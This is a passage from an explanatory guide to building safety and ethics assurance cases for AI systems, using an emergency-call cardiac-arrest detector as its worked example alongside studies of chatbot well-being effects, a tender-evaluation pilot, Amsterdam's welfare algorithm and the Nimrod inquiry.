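Energy is the easiest part because it has an agreed unit. An engineer can divide the power a server draws by the number of calls it processes in an hour to get the energy per call. Multiplying this by the carbon intensity of the local electricity gives the emissions per call.

Suppose the emergency-call system runs on a server that draws 1 kilowatt all year, at a centre that takes 130,000 calls a year. The server uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 67 watt-hours per call. If generating each kilowatt-hour emits 200 grams of carbon dioxide, the total is about 1.8 tonnes a year.

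This figure leaves out the electricity that Corti used to train the model. If several ambulance services share the model, someone has to decide how much of that electricity to count for each service. Developers don't always know how much energy training took. McCormack and Bendechache note that the EU's AI Act suggests counting the mathematical operations used in training instead of estimating the energy. That count is useful for comparing the size of models, but efficient hardware can perform the same operations with much less electricity.

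The figure also excludes emissions from ambulances. If an unnecessary journey covers 20 kilometres in a vehicle that emits 300 grams per kilometre, it adds 6 kilograms. About 300 such journeys would equal the server's emissions for a year, and acting on every alert in the Copenhagen trial would have added about five times that many journeys. An author who measured only the server could report a precise figure that omits the larger source of emissions.

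Even a complete emissions total must be judged against a threshold, and there is no general rule for how many tonnes of carbon dioxide an ambulance service may emit to recognise cardiac arrests sooner. The safety case author can compare the total with the centre's emissions before the system was installed or with those of an alternative system.

### Work and skills

An employer can count jobs, hours and pay from its own records, but these figures change for many reasons. If a dispatch centre employs fewer people two years after installing the software, the cause could be the software, a budget cut or a merger. McCormack and Bendechache also include the treatment of the workers AI systems depend on, some of whom are badly paid. For the emergency-call system, these would include anyone who labelled the recorded calls, and the evidence would have to come from Corti or its contractors.

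Skills are easier to connect to a particular system. Every year, the centre could repeat the simulated-call test it ran before installation. If 65 dispatchers each handled 20 simulated cardiac arrests and recognised about 80 per cent of them, the difference in recognition rate between two rounds would be accurate to within roughly 3 percentage points, assuming the results are independent. That would be enough to detect a serious decline, but not a slow one in its first year.

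After several years, many dispatchers will never have worked without the software. They will have no score from before they used it, so the centre can compare them only with previous recruits, who may have had different training. Ambulance services that never installed the software could provide a comparison, if any remain.

### Users' well-being

Giving a chatbot to people who have never had one lets researchers measure its effects only on new users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from people who already relied on it.

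They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device.

Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a change of this size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The 14-day group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Some participants said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI system. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional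 state, broader psychological well-being or time spent working. In a follow-up survey of 442 people two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between people who choose to use AI and people who don't. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. In the 14-day group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for this difference. They had chosen a sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded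 the people most attached to it.

A trial of friendlier chatbots produced a different result. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of them every weekday. The warmer versions made people more attached to the chatbot and lifted their mood immediately after a conversation, though the lift in mood faded. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones had no discernible effect on emotional health. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect from warmth is unlikely.

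Studies with other designs support narrower claims. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that brief chatbot conversations improved people's momentary well-being compared with journaling. This is relevant to a claim about how people feel right after using a product, but the fading effect in the four-week trial is a reason not to extend it to their lives in general. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that an app built to support well-being benefited students. To cite that result, a developer of a general-purpose assistant would have to argue that the two products work in the same way.

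Developers have records that outside researchers usually lack. OpenAI and MIT analysed more than 3 million conversations and ran a trial for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Such records show how people use a product, but not whether it makes them lonely, since lonely people may use it more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which reports a four-week trial with 981 people, has the same problem. The types of chatbot and conversation that the researchers assigned had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

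### Institutions and democracy

An experiment can show whether a conversation changes someone's opinion. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which tailoring political arguments to each person had only a small effect on an AI system's persuasiveness compared with changes such as using a larger model. A developer could run a similar experiment on its own product within days.

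A change of opinion is a weak proxy for the health of a democracy. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have met the same argument elsewhere, whether the change lasted until an election, or whether supporters of every party used the same tool. Surveys of public trust and voter turnout figures are closer measures of democratic health, but everything else in politics affects them too. Nobody yet knows, therefore, how to complete an argument that one chatbot has not damaged democracy.

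The emergency-call system could affect trust in a public institution, though it has little to do with elections. People who know that software is listening might hesitate to call or leave out embarrassing details. The ambulance service could survey the public about this before and after installation. It would also have to check whether people behave differently, perhaps by looking for a change in how soon they call after a patient collapses.

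### Why it is hard to isolate one system's effect

Whether the loneliness trial counts for or against the claim depends on the definition of well-being. A developer who defined it as emotional state could cite the trial as finding no significant harm from AI assistants, but one who included loneliness would have to treat it as counter-evidence. For the emergency-call system, a broad definition might include survivors' quality of life, dispatchers' job satisfaction, and what else the ambulance service could have done with the money. As with fairness, the safety case's author has to argue for construct validity, but there is less agreement about which properties to include.

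Supporting a claim about an effect also requires knowing what would have happened without the system. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 British adults to talk to the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 75 per cent of those who discussed a problem later reported following the advice, but two to three weeks after the conversation their well-being had changed no more than that of the control group. Since both groups had used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either was better off than people who had used none.

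Zhao and colleagues expect comparisons between people who use AI and people who don't to become harder as non-users become rarer. Taking AI away from users is a useful substitute, but someone who gives up an assistant for two weeks may differ from someone who never had one. An ambulance service that plans to install the software in several dispatch centres can avoid this problem if, before installation begins, it chooses the order at random and uses the centres still waiting as the comparison.

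Even a good baseline may not isolate the effect of one system. Zhao and colleagues blocked many AI services at once, so the developer of one assistant can't tell how much of the effect of 0.10 standard deviations its own product accounts for. In a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether personalised chatbots changed users' attitudes more than an ordinary one. Several changes came mainly from repeated use of any chatbot, so a developer who had tested only the personalised version might have credited personalisation with effects it didn't have. Survival after a cardiac arrest depends on volunteers, public defibrillators, ambulance times and hospital treatment as well as on dispatchers. If survival in a Welsh district rises after the service installs the software, the safety case still needs evidence that the software contributed.

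Randomisation solves this problem for survival in principle, but one centre would have to wait decades for the answer. Suppose 10 per cent of patients survive without alerts and the alerts raise this to 11 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of arrests needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

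The trial would need about 29,500 arrests. A centre with 900 a year would take almost 33 years to collect them, even though the alerts would save about nine extra patients a year there if they were used on every call. Twenty centres that size could finish in less than two years. They would have to agree on one protocol and one version of the software, which a supplier that updates its model regularly might resist.

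Effects on users can also take longer to appear than a typical trial lasts. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. It links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. Of 1,182 people who completed the first survey, only 439 completed the second. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but they did not randomly assign people to use the service. The study covered a more realistic period than the two-week loneliness trial but provides much weaker evidence of what caused the change.

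The last difficulty is that a total can hide harm to one group, even if every effect is measured perfectly. Suppose the alerts save five patients a year, but two others die waiting for ambulances occupied by false alerts. The net total would be three lives saved. Under the top-level claim for the Welsh centre, no group of patients may be at greater risk than without the software, so if both patients who died came from the same rural district, the total would not support the claim. The ambulance service can investigate this within months by checking its dispatch records for calls that waited while a crew attended a false alert, and comparing districts.

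Other gains and losses don't share a unit. Health economists can add up years of life and adjust them for quality, but that total leaves out the dispatchers' lost skills and the carbon dioxide from extra journeys. A single score covering all of these would depend heavily on the price assigned to each, and the people who bear the losses might reasonably reject those prices. This is another reason to keep a separate branch for each effect.

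### IEEE 7010 and national well-being indicators

The best-known attempt at a general method is IEEE 7010, a recommended practice from the engineering association IEEE (2020) for assessing how AI affects human well-being. It draws on well-being indices that researchers already consider scientifically valid and on consultation with the people affected. Developers can use it to guide design, manage risks, and identify unintended users and effects. IEEE published it partly in response to what it saw as a tendency to judge AI's value to society largely by economic production.

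This approach lets the author of a safety case use established questions, rather than invent a questionnaire that happens to favour the product, and compare the answers with those of the wider population. Consultation can also reveal effects that engineers would miss. In *IEEE 7010*, Musikanski, Havens and colleagues (2020) describe the standard as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI, and acknowledge that considering well-being throughout a system's life is challenging. IEEE has since set up the *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* to continue the work and promote ecological sustainability alongside well-being.

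But this method has not settled how to measure benefit. Three years later, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) included the standard in its review and still described robust metrics for fairness and beneficence as a challenge. As with the EU checklist, a completed assessment is evidence of the team's work, but a claim about well-being also needs evidence of results.

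National indicators are usually too coarse to provide those results for a single system. Many countries ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. If the emergency-call system raised the satisfaction of 1,000 patients and relatives by a full point in a country of 3 million people, the national average would rise by about 0.0003 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, a survey of 10,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.04 points, more than a hundred times the effect. An unchanged national average would be equally poor evidence that the software had harmed nobody.

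The same questions are more useful when researchers ask the people a system directly affects. The centre could ask its 65 dispatchers about life satisfaction, stress and control over their work before installation and at intervals afterwards. With the same spread of answers, the average for life satisfaction would be accurate only to about half a point, so the survey could detect only a large change. Questions about work would probably show the software's effects more clearly, since it can affect a dispatcher's shift much more than the rest of their life. Callers and bereaved relatives are harder to survey, because a questionnaire about a recent cardiac arrest could distress them.

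## What to write when the evidence falls short of the claim

A safety case author might plan to claim that a system is good for the people who use it, when a survey of 65 dispatchers shows only that their work has not become much more stressful. Gaps like this are common in the branches on fairness and well-being. The author can look for more evidence, change the claim, or admit that the claim has no support.

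### Weakening a claim from the bottom up

Authors often divide a claim into smaller ones before finding that evidence is missing or, more often, doesn't cover the lowest goal. Under SCSC's rule for this situation, the author first searches for more evidence. If the search fails, the author rewrites the lowest goal to match what the existing evidence supports, making it less specific or setting tighter bounds on it. The author then goes back up the diagram and checks every goal that depended on the old wording. Several may need rewriting, and the whole branch may end up weaker.

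Suppose the developer has tested the emergency-call system on calls in English but has too few recordings in Welsh. The author of the safety case then has to add "reported in English" to the goal "The software flags at least 80 per cent of confirmed arrests". The goal above it, that alerts do not put patients at greater risk, now holds only for patients whose callers speak English. The top-level claim covers a centre that takes calls in both languages, so the author has to exclude Welsh calls from the system's use or admit that the claim lacks support. Excluding them also changes how the centre works, because somebody has to switch the software off for those calls.

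If an author rewrites only the lowest goal, that goal will be true, but it won't establish the broader claim above it. Confirmation bias makes this gap easy to overlook, and many readers look only at the top of the diagram.

SCSC also asks authors to acknowledge when evidence comes from another version of the system or rests on outdated assumptions. If a fault in one item could undermine a claim, the author should add other items where possible. But two items can share a fault. For example, the 2014 recordings and the live calls from Copenhagen would both overstate detection if the arrest registry tended to omit the arrests hardest to recognise. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against pooling evidence without checking for shared faults.

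### Narrowing the claim or using a proxy

Narrowing a claim means giving up some of the system's uses. Lee and colleagues call the result a constrained claim. In one of their examples, the claim is that a system is safe when authorised employees use it on text from internal sources. Such a claim needs a control that keeps the system within those limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends listing the tasks and conditions that the claim covers, along with the changes that would require new restrictions or tests.

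Narrowing the claim can also move a problem to another branch. If the ambulance service excludes calls in Welsh, the safety branch becomes easier to support, but Welsh speakers lose any benefit from the alerts.

An author who measures a proxy can keep the broader claim, but must also claim that the proxy tracks the property. Suppose a centre can't follow patients into hospital and instead measures how soon callers start chest compressions. Amann and colleagues give a medical reason to connect this with survival, because patients are unlikely to survive after 15 minutes without CPR. But in the HeartRunner trial, more CPR from bystanders did not significantly improve survival, which is a reason to doubt the connection. An author who can't resolve that doubt should drop the claim about survival and claim only that callers start compressions sooner.

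### Comparing with current practice

A comparative claim covers how the system compares with an alternative, not whether it is good enough in itself. Lee and colleagues call this a marginal safety claim and recommend it where nobody can measure absolute safety. It suits the emergency-call system because dispatchers already miss some cardiac arrests.

The comparison is not very informative if the comparator performs poorly. For example, a centre so short of staff that its dispatchers missed half of all arrests would be easy to match. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often failed to state whether anyone had assured the baseline, or failed to set a numerical limit. An author should name the comparator, the property compared and the largest acceptable difference, and explain why the comparator is a suitable standard.

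### CSIRO's tender evaluation case

Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, made a comparative claim about a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Traditionally, two people independently score each bid on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk, then settle differences through discussion or with a third person's help. The pilot replaced one reviewer with GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring criteria together. The team did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

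No tender has a definitively correct score, so the team compared the new pair of reviewers with the old one. The top-level claim was that, on the measures chosen, the new pair is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as two human reviewers. The team defined the marginal risk as:

MR = R(AI + human) − R(human + human)

R is meant to cover nine things: performance, reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, compliance, cost and resilience. A negative result favours the new process.

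To gather evidence, the team prepared 200 synthetic tenders using historical scoring rubrics. AI–human and human–human pairs assessed the tenders independently under the same protocol. The team measured agreement between reviewers, "fairness deviation" and the quality of the written justifications, but reported figures only for agreement.

| Measure | Two human reviewers | AI and human reviewer | Threshold |
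|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency between reviewers | 3.0% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Fairness deviation | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Quality of justifications | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The marginal risk for inconsistency was therefore −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues concluded that the new process was no worse than the old one and stayed below the threshold with 95 per cent confidence. They considered it safe to adopt alongside the existing process or as a partial replacement, and recommended continuing to monitor agreement and fairness.

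The 5-point threshold is a weak test. In the general version of their method, Lee and colleagues apply it to the difference between the two processes, which would allow an inconsistency rate of 8 per cent, more than twice the human rate. In the tender case, they apply it to the new pair's own rate, which is 2.8 per cent. A new process with a rate of 4.9 per cent would pass that test and still be clearly worse than the old one.

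The confidence level is also hard to check because they give no interval. If each tender counted once, as either consistent or inconsistent, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the new pair would be about 1.3 to 6.1 per cent, which extends past the threshold. The interval could be narrower if the 2.8 per cent is an average over many scores for each tender.

### Whether "no worse than human reviewers" supports a claim of fairness

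Agreement between reviewers measures consistency, and reviewers can be consistently unfair. Suppose human reviewers mark down every bid from a small firm by 10 points out of 100. An AI reviewer with the same bias would agree with them perfectly. One that scored small firms fairly would differ from them by 10 points on each of those bids, so the biased AI reviewer would score higher on agreement.

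Figures for fairness deviation might have helped, depending on how the team defined it. The team could, for instance, have compared how each process scored equally good bids from small and large firms. If the gap was no larger with the AI reviewer, this would support a claim that the new process treats small firms no worse than the old one did. Synthetic tenders might still understate the gap if they lacked details that trigger bias, such as a supplier's name or style of English.

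To claim "fair" rather than "no less fair than before", the author would have to argue that the old process was fair. Lee and colleagues did not argue for their comparator, review by two humans, because procurement policy already accepts it. That is a sensible reason to choose it for comparison, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested it for bias.

Conditions in use may also differ from those in the test. The test reviewers worked independently, while the pilot system is meant to help the remaining human reviewer by producing assessments and justifications. A person who reads the AI's assessment first may be more inclined to agree with it. The inconsistency rate would then fall because the government had lost its independent second opinion. The published figures support the claim that an AI–human pair was about as consistent as a human–human pair on synthetic tenders, but they do not support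 the word "fair" in the top-level claim.

### Claiming a process or an agreement

An author with no evidence about results can still claim that the team followed a process. Burr and Leslie give the example of a hospital triage tool whose developers asked a panel of experts to check the data for bias. They think a claim about this panel may be necessary in a fairness case but can't justify the top-level goal alone. SCSC also accepts evidence about process as one part of an argument. Zhou and Chen require specific evidence that the system satisfies the ethical principles. If the panel's report is the only evidence, the author should replace the goal about fair treatment with "Independent experts checked the data for bias".

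Other goals depend on value judgements that no test can settle, such as whether a 5-point gap in detection between two languages is tolerable. The author can justify these by citing the judgement of the people affected. In Burr and Leslie's example, a team justifies its fairness measure by explaining that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it after discussion. This supports the choice of measure, but the team still has to show that the software meets it.

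The claim then depends on who took part and how much influence they had. Porter and colleagues warn that self-interested parties with money and powerful voices could dominate the discussion. One remedy from philosophy is to ask participants to reason as if they didn't know their own position in society. Porter and colleagues think it is more practical to give everyone the shared aim of reaching a decision they could justify to all those affected. They recommend that the most vulnerable groups be adequately represented and that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion focused on that aim.

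### Setting limits, leaving a gap or not deploying

If the evidence supports a claim only under certain conditions, the author can set limits and have staff monitor them. Lee and colleagues describe a claim that a system is safe within tested limits and halts or hands control to a person when it leaves them. At most a tenth of the studies they reviewed connected claims to monitoring and governance after deployment.

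Relying on monitoring means accepting less assurance before deployment, and people face the risk while the data accumulates. Suppose speakers of a minority language report 18 cardiac arrests a year, and the software will be switched off for that language if it misses seven or more in a year. If the software really detects 80 per cent of arrests, it would reach that limit by chance in about 5 per cent of years. If it detects only 60 per cent, it would reach the limit in about 63 per cent of years, so the service would have more than a one in three chance of not noticing the problem in the first year.

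The author can also leave the goal undeveloped, which keeps its original wording but gives up any conclusion that depends on it. How serious this is depends on the stage of the project. Burr and Leslie recount Kelly's advice to write a safety argument in three stages, starting with an outline of the objectives and the evidence the team expects to collect. Undeveloped goals are normal in an outline, but in the version a service uses to decide whether to switch the software on, each one is a risk that somebody with authority has to accept or refuse.

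Refusing means not deploying the system, which Burr and Leslie consider right if the risks outweigh the benefits or if the team finds that it poorly understands the tool's purpose. The service then loses any good the system would have done. A compromise is to collect the missing evidence first by running the software without showing its alerts, as Copenhagen did for its control group. The service would still need permission to process the calls.

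### Rewriting "the system is fair"

Burr and Leslie give "This decision support tool is fair" as an example of a claim that is too vague, because readers can't tell which notion of fairness it refers to. They suggest claiming instead that healthcare professionals' use of the tool in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity. This claim is clearer because it identifies the system, the setting and the ethical goal. But it is not much easier to support, since "health equity" still needs a measure and "can help" would be hard to refute.

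For the emergency-call system, the author might first replace "fair" with the claim that the software's detection rate for cardiac arrests is at most 5 percentage points lower in Welsh than in English. Too few callers report cardiac arrests in Welsh to test this, so the author can instead ask how to protect Welsh speakers without knowing the detection rate. One way is to switch the software off whenever a caller speaks Welsh. The goal then becomes "Callers' use of Welsh does not put patients at greater risk than they would face without the software", with three goals beneath it.

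| Goal | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| The software is off during calls in Welsh, and the dispatcher's screen shows this | A test of the switch and the display |
| Dispatchers ask Welsh-speaking callers about consciousness and breathing as often as before installation | An audit of recorded calls, including calls that did not concern an arrest |
| Welsh-speaking dispatchers recognise simulated arrests at a rate at most 5 points lower than before | Simulated calls before and after installation |

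The third goal is included because dispatchers who get used to alerts on English calls might become worse at recognising arrests without them. Suppose ten dispatchers speak Welsh, each handles 20 simulated arrests per round, and they recognise about 80 per cent. A comparison between two rounds would be accurate to about 8 percentage points. With 50 simulated arrests each, it would be accurate to about 5 points, which is barely enough to support the goal even if the rate didn't fall at all.

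This branch protects Welsh speakers from added risk but doesn't give them equal benefit. The author should say so openly. Welsh speakers might reasonably object to the unequal benefit.

The branch also covers only language. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the developers trained and tested the Copenhagen model on recorded calls and used no other personal data. Recordings reveal a caller's language but are a poor guide to ethnicity or income. Unless the service can get data on ethnicity and income elsewhere, it can't support a claim that no group is at greater risk.

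### Rewriting "the system benefits society"

The top-level claim requires only that the software does not damage society, so the author can separate benefit from harm and then replace "society" with effects on particular people. One goal could be that other emergency callers in each district wait on average no more than 30 seconds longer for an ambulance than before installation. The ambulance service has the records to check this, though the people who would wait need to agree to the limit. The author would also need to compare the results with those from a centre without the software.

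Another goal could limit carbon dioxide emissions from the server and any extra ambulance journeys to 10 tonnes a year. In the earlier illustration, the server accounted for 1.8 tonnes. Acting on every alert in the 16-month Copenhagen trial would have added about 1,140 journeys a year, or 6.8 tonnes. The total of 8.6 tonnes is below the limit, but longer journeys in rural Wales could push emissions above it. A third goal, that software listening to calls does not make people hesitate to call, would stay undeveloped until the service had surveyed the public.

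There is much less evidence of benefit. The Copenhagen results support a claim that the software detects more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, but not that dispatchers recognise more arrests when they see its alerts.

After dropping the claim of benefit, the author can't use it to justify risks elsewhere in the case, such as extra false alerts that a service might want to accept in return for saving lives. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Hansson's principle that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". Until a trial demonstrates the benefit, the author has to show that the risks are acceptable without it.

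### The revised top-level claim

The author follows SCSC's rule and carries both rewrites up to the top claim in the diagram. That claim becomes "Use of the emergency-call system for calls in English at the dispatch centre is acceptably safe", and three of its context statements change.

| Context | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Alerts during live calls | Alerts during live calls in English, with the software off for calls in Welsh |
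| Harm | Includes any damage to society or the environment | Includes longer waits for other callers, reluctance to call, and emissions above the agreed limit |
| Acceptably safe | No group of patients or callers is at greater risk than without the software | No language group or district is at greater risk; the effect on other groups is unknown |

Even this claim is not yet supported, because the goal about reluctance to call is undeveloped and the service has yet to collect much of the other evidence. The author could remove reluctance from the list of harms, but only by giving a reason that readers could challenge, and a lack of evidence is not such a reason.

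### Real assurance or a hidden gap

Burr and Leslie acknowledge that an organisation could use an ethical assurance case to make a bad project look respectable. They reply that a written argument lets critics find its weak steps and demand improvements or take legal action. They also cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that trust requires ways to check one another's claims. This is a good answer if outsiders can see the case and it contains claims about results. If it contains only claims about process, outsiders can confirm, for example, that a meeting took place, but they can't tell how the system treats people.

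Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm is a hard test for both kinds of claim. The model, Smart Check, used 15 data points to select benefit applications for an employee to investigate further, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, sought advice from academics and consultants, and chose an explainable model. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city corrected the model. According to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the model was biased again in a live pilot, including against women. It also did no better than human caseworkers, and the city shelved it in autumn 2024.

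The city could truthfully have said that it had audited and corrected the model, but it would have been wrong to claim on that basis that the model treated applicants fairly. The pilot exposed the problem because it measured results on real applications. A process that includes such a test, and an official willing to act on the results, gives more assurance than one that ends with an audit.

The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients. The council sharply criticised the project, but the city went ahead with the pilot. A goal stating that the city had consulted affected people would have been true but misleading. Anyone who rests a claim on people's judgement has to report what those people decided and whether it changed anything.

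People involved in the project disagree about its lesson. Some question whether responsible-AI methods can deliver what they promise, while others think that certain uses of AI are incompatible with human rights however carefully a city builds the system. In a safety case, how much weight to give evidence that a team followed a method depends largely on that method's record. Civil aviation can give weight to its development process because aircraft software has a long history of good results. Few systems built under responsible-AI guidelines have faced independent scrutiny, so evidence that a team followed those guidelines deserves much less weight.

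Deliberation can support a value judgement, such as the choice of a threshold, if the participants were free to reject the proposal. It can't establish whether the software meets the threshold. If the author puts either kind of claim beneath a goal that still contains the word "fair", the author hides the gap between the evidence and the goal.

Outsiders can check results even when the data is confidential. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing its records of real applicants, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the records and returned aggregate results. An ambulance service could let outsiders test its claims in the same way without releasing any call records.

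## Reviewing the case and keeping it current

Outsiders can test how the emergency-call system treats callers, but someone also has to judge whether the results support the claims in its safety case. SCSC recommends doing this several times during the project, ideally with the people who will eventually accept or reject the case. They rarely commit to an unfinished argument, so the realistic aim is for them to confirm that they have seen no serious flaw so far. If they can't take part, someone in the organisation who hasn't been closely involved in the work can review the case as if the decision were theirs and identify anything they find unconvincing.

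### A staged review of one branch

SCSC's review has four steps and ends with an audit of the evidence. Each step is harder than the one before and relies on it, so reviewers who can't finish a step may do better to return the case to its author. Reviewers often have to extract the argument from the documents first, and then comment more on presentation than on reasoning.

Suppose the safety case for the Welsh centre contains a flawed branch. Its upper goal is "The software detects cardiac arrests reliably in calls in English". The strategy beneath it is "Detection is equally good in towns and in the countryside". Below that, one goal is that the software flags at least 80 per cent of confirmed arrests in calls from towns, and a second is that it does the same in calls from rural areas. A test on recorded calls supports the goal about towns. The diagram also contains a solution, the dispatchers'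 training records, with no arrow leading to it.

| Step | What reviewers do | What they find in this branch |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Identify the claims, strategies, context and evidence | The strategy is really a claim |
| Well-formedness | Look for loops, unsupported goals and loose pieces | The rural goal has no evidence and no diamond to mark it as undeveloped; the training records support nothing |
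| Expressive sufficiency | Check that a reader could follow the reasoning | "Reliably" has no definition, and no context lists the rural districts |
| Criticism and defeat | Ask whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion | The test covered only towns, used an older version of the software and barely met the target |
| Evidence audit | Open the evidence and compare it with the claim | The testers left out 20 arrests because the recordings were poor |

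SCSC lists six things to examine in the fourth step. Reviewers ask whether the evidence covers the whole conclusion, whether separate items are independent, and whether the claim is too narrow or too broad. They consider how directly the evidence bears on the claim, how relevant it is, and whether a small change in it would overturn the conclusion. In this branch, the software flagged 162 of 200 arrests, or 81 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from about 75 to 86 per cent, so the true rate could easily be below 80 per cent.

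The audit makes this worse, in a way nobody could have seen from the diagram. If the software would have missed all 20 excluded arrests, its detection rate falls to 74 per cent, and even if it would have flagged half of them, the rate is only 78 per cent.

### Adding and answering defeaters

A reviewer can record each problem as a defeater. Some defeaters are evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as an incident log showing a failure that the author says has never happened. Others leave the premises unchallenged but show that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In SCSC's example, someone driving at 80 miles per hour seems to be breaking the speed limit, but that doesn't follow if the road is private.

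When several goals jointly support an upper goal, a reviewer can't challenge the arrow from just one of them. The reviewer has to challenge the strategy that connects them to the upper goal, and if the author left the strategy out, someone must add it. If the challenge succeeds, the upper goal needs new support, but it isn't necessarily false.

A team can treat a challenged part of the case as defeated until someone answers the challenge, or treat the challenge as an open question until the team has considered it. The first convention is stricter and seems better for a system that could harm people, because under it an author can't ignore a challenge and still present the goal as supported.

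In the Welsh example, the developer could answer the defeater about the older version by replaying all 220 recordings on the current one. If the detection rate was 78 per cent, the author would have to lower the target, explain why the lower figure is acceptable, and update the claims that depend on it in the diagram. The defeater about rural calls would stay open until somebody collected recordings of them. The manager accountable for the service could accept that doubt, with a written reason, or keep the software off in rural districts.

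Someone can always think of another defeater for an inductive argument, so reviewers need a stopping point. SCSC recommends following a systematic process to its end and using expert judgement. Teams can keep the answered defeaters in a separate diagram, which gives auditors a record without cluttering the main argument.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's inquiry, recounted in his *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), found that leaking fuel had met a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's existing safety case had failed to address that missing protection.

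The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the work but left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. These included the fire hazard that destroyed XV230. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems still gave the impression that it had completed the task properly.

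In GSN, an open hazard is a goal without support, so reviewers who reached the second step of a staged review should have stopped there. They would also have needed to check the records themselves. Tim Kelly, the safety engineer whose method SCSC adopted, had warned about diagrams where the claim that all identified hazards are under control is backed only by a reference to a hazard log.

The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in military safety cases generally. Many were long, obscure and written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as designed, without considering how they had aged. Auditors checked the process more than the substance. Few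 people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the Nimrod safety case existed. Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases in his Ladbroke Grove inquiry.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter "risk cases", written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He hoped the new name would remind everyone to manage risk rather than assume safety. The armed forces kept the term "safety case", but the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on air system safety cases, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on Nimrod. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

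### Confirmation bias

Nimrod could be an example of a good method badly applied, but some critics blame the method itself. The best known is the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues in her 2011 working paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that someone who sets out to show a system is safe tends to notice the evidence that it is and explain away the rest. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* makes a related criticism of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

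In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections to safety cases, such as the belief that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

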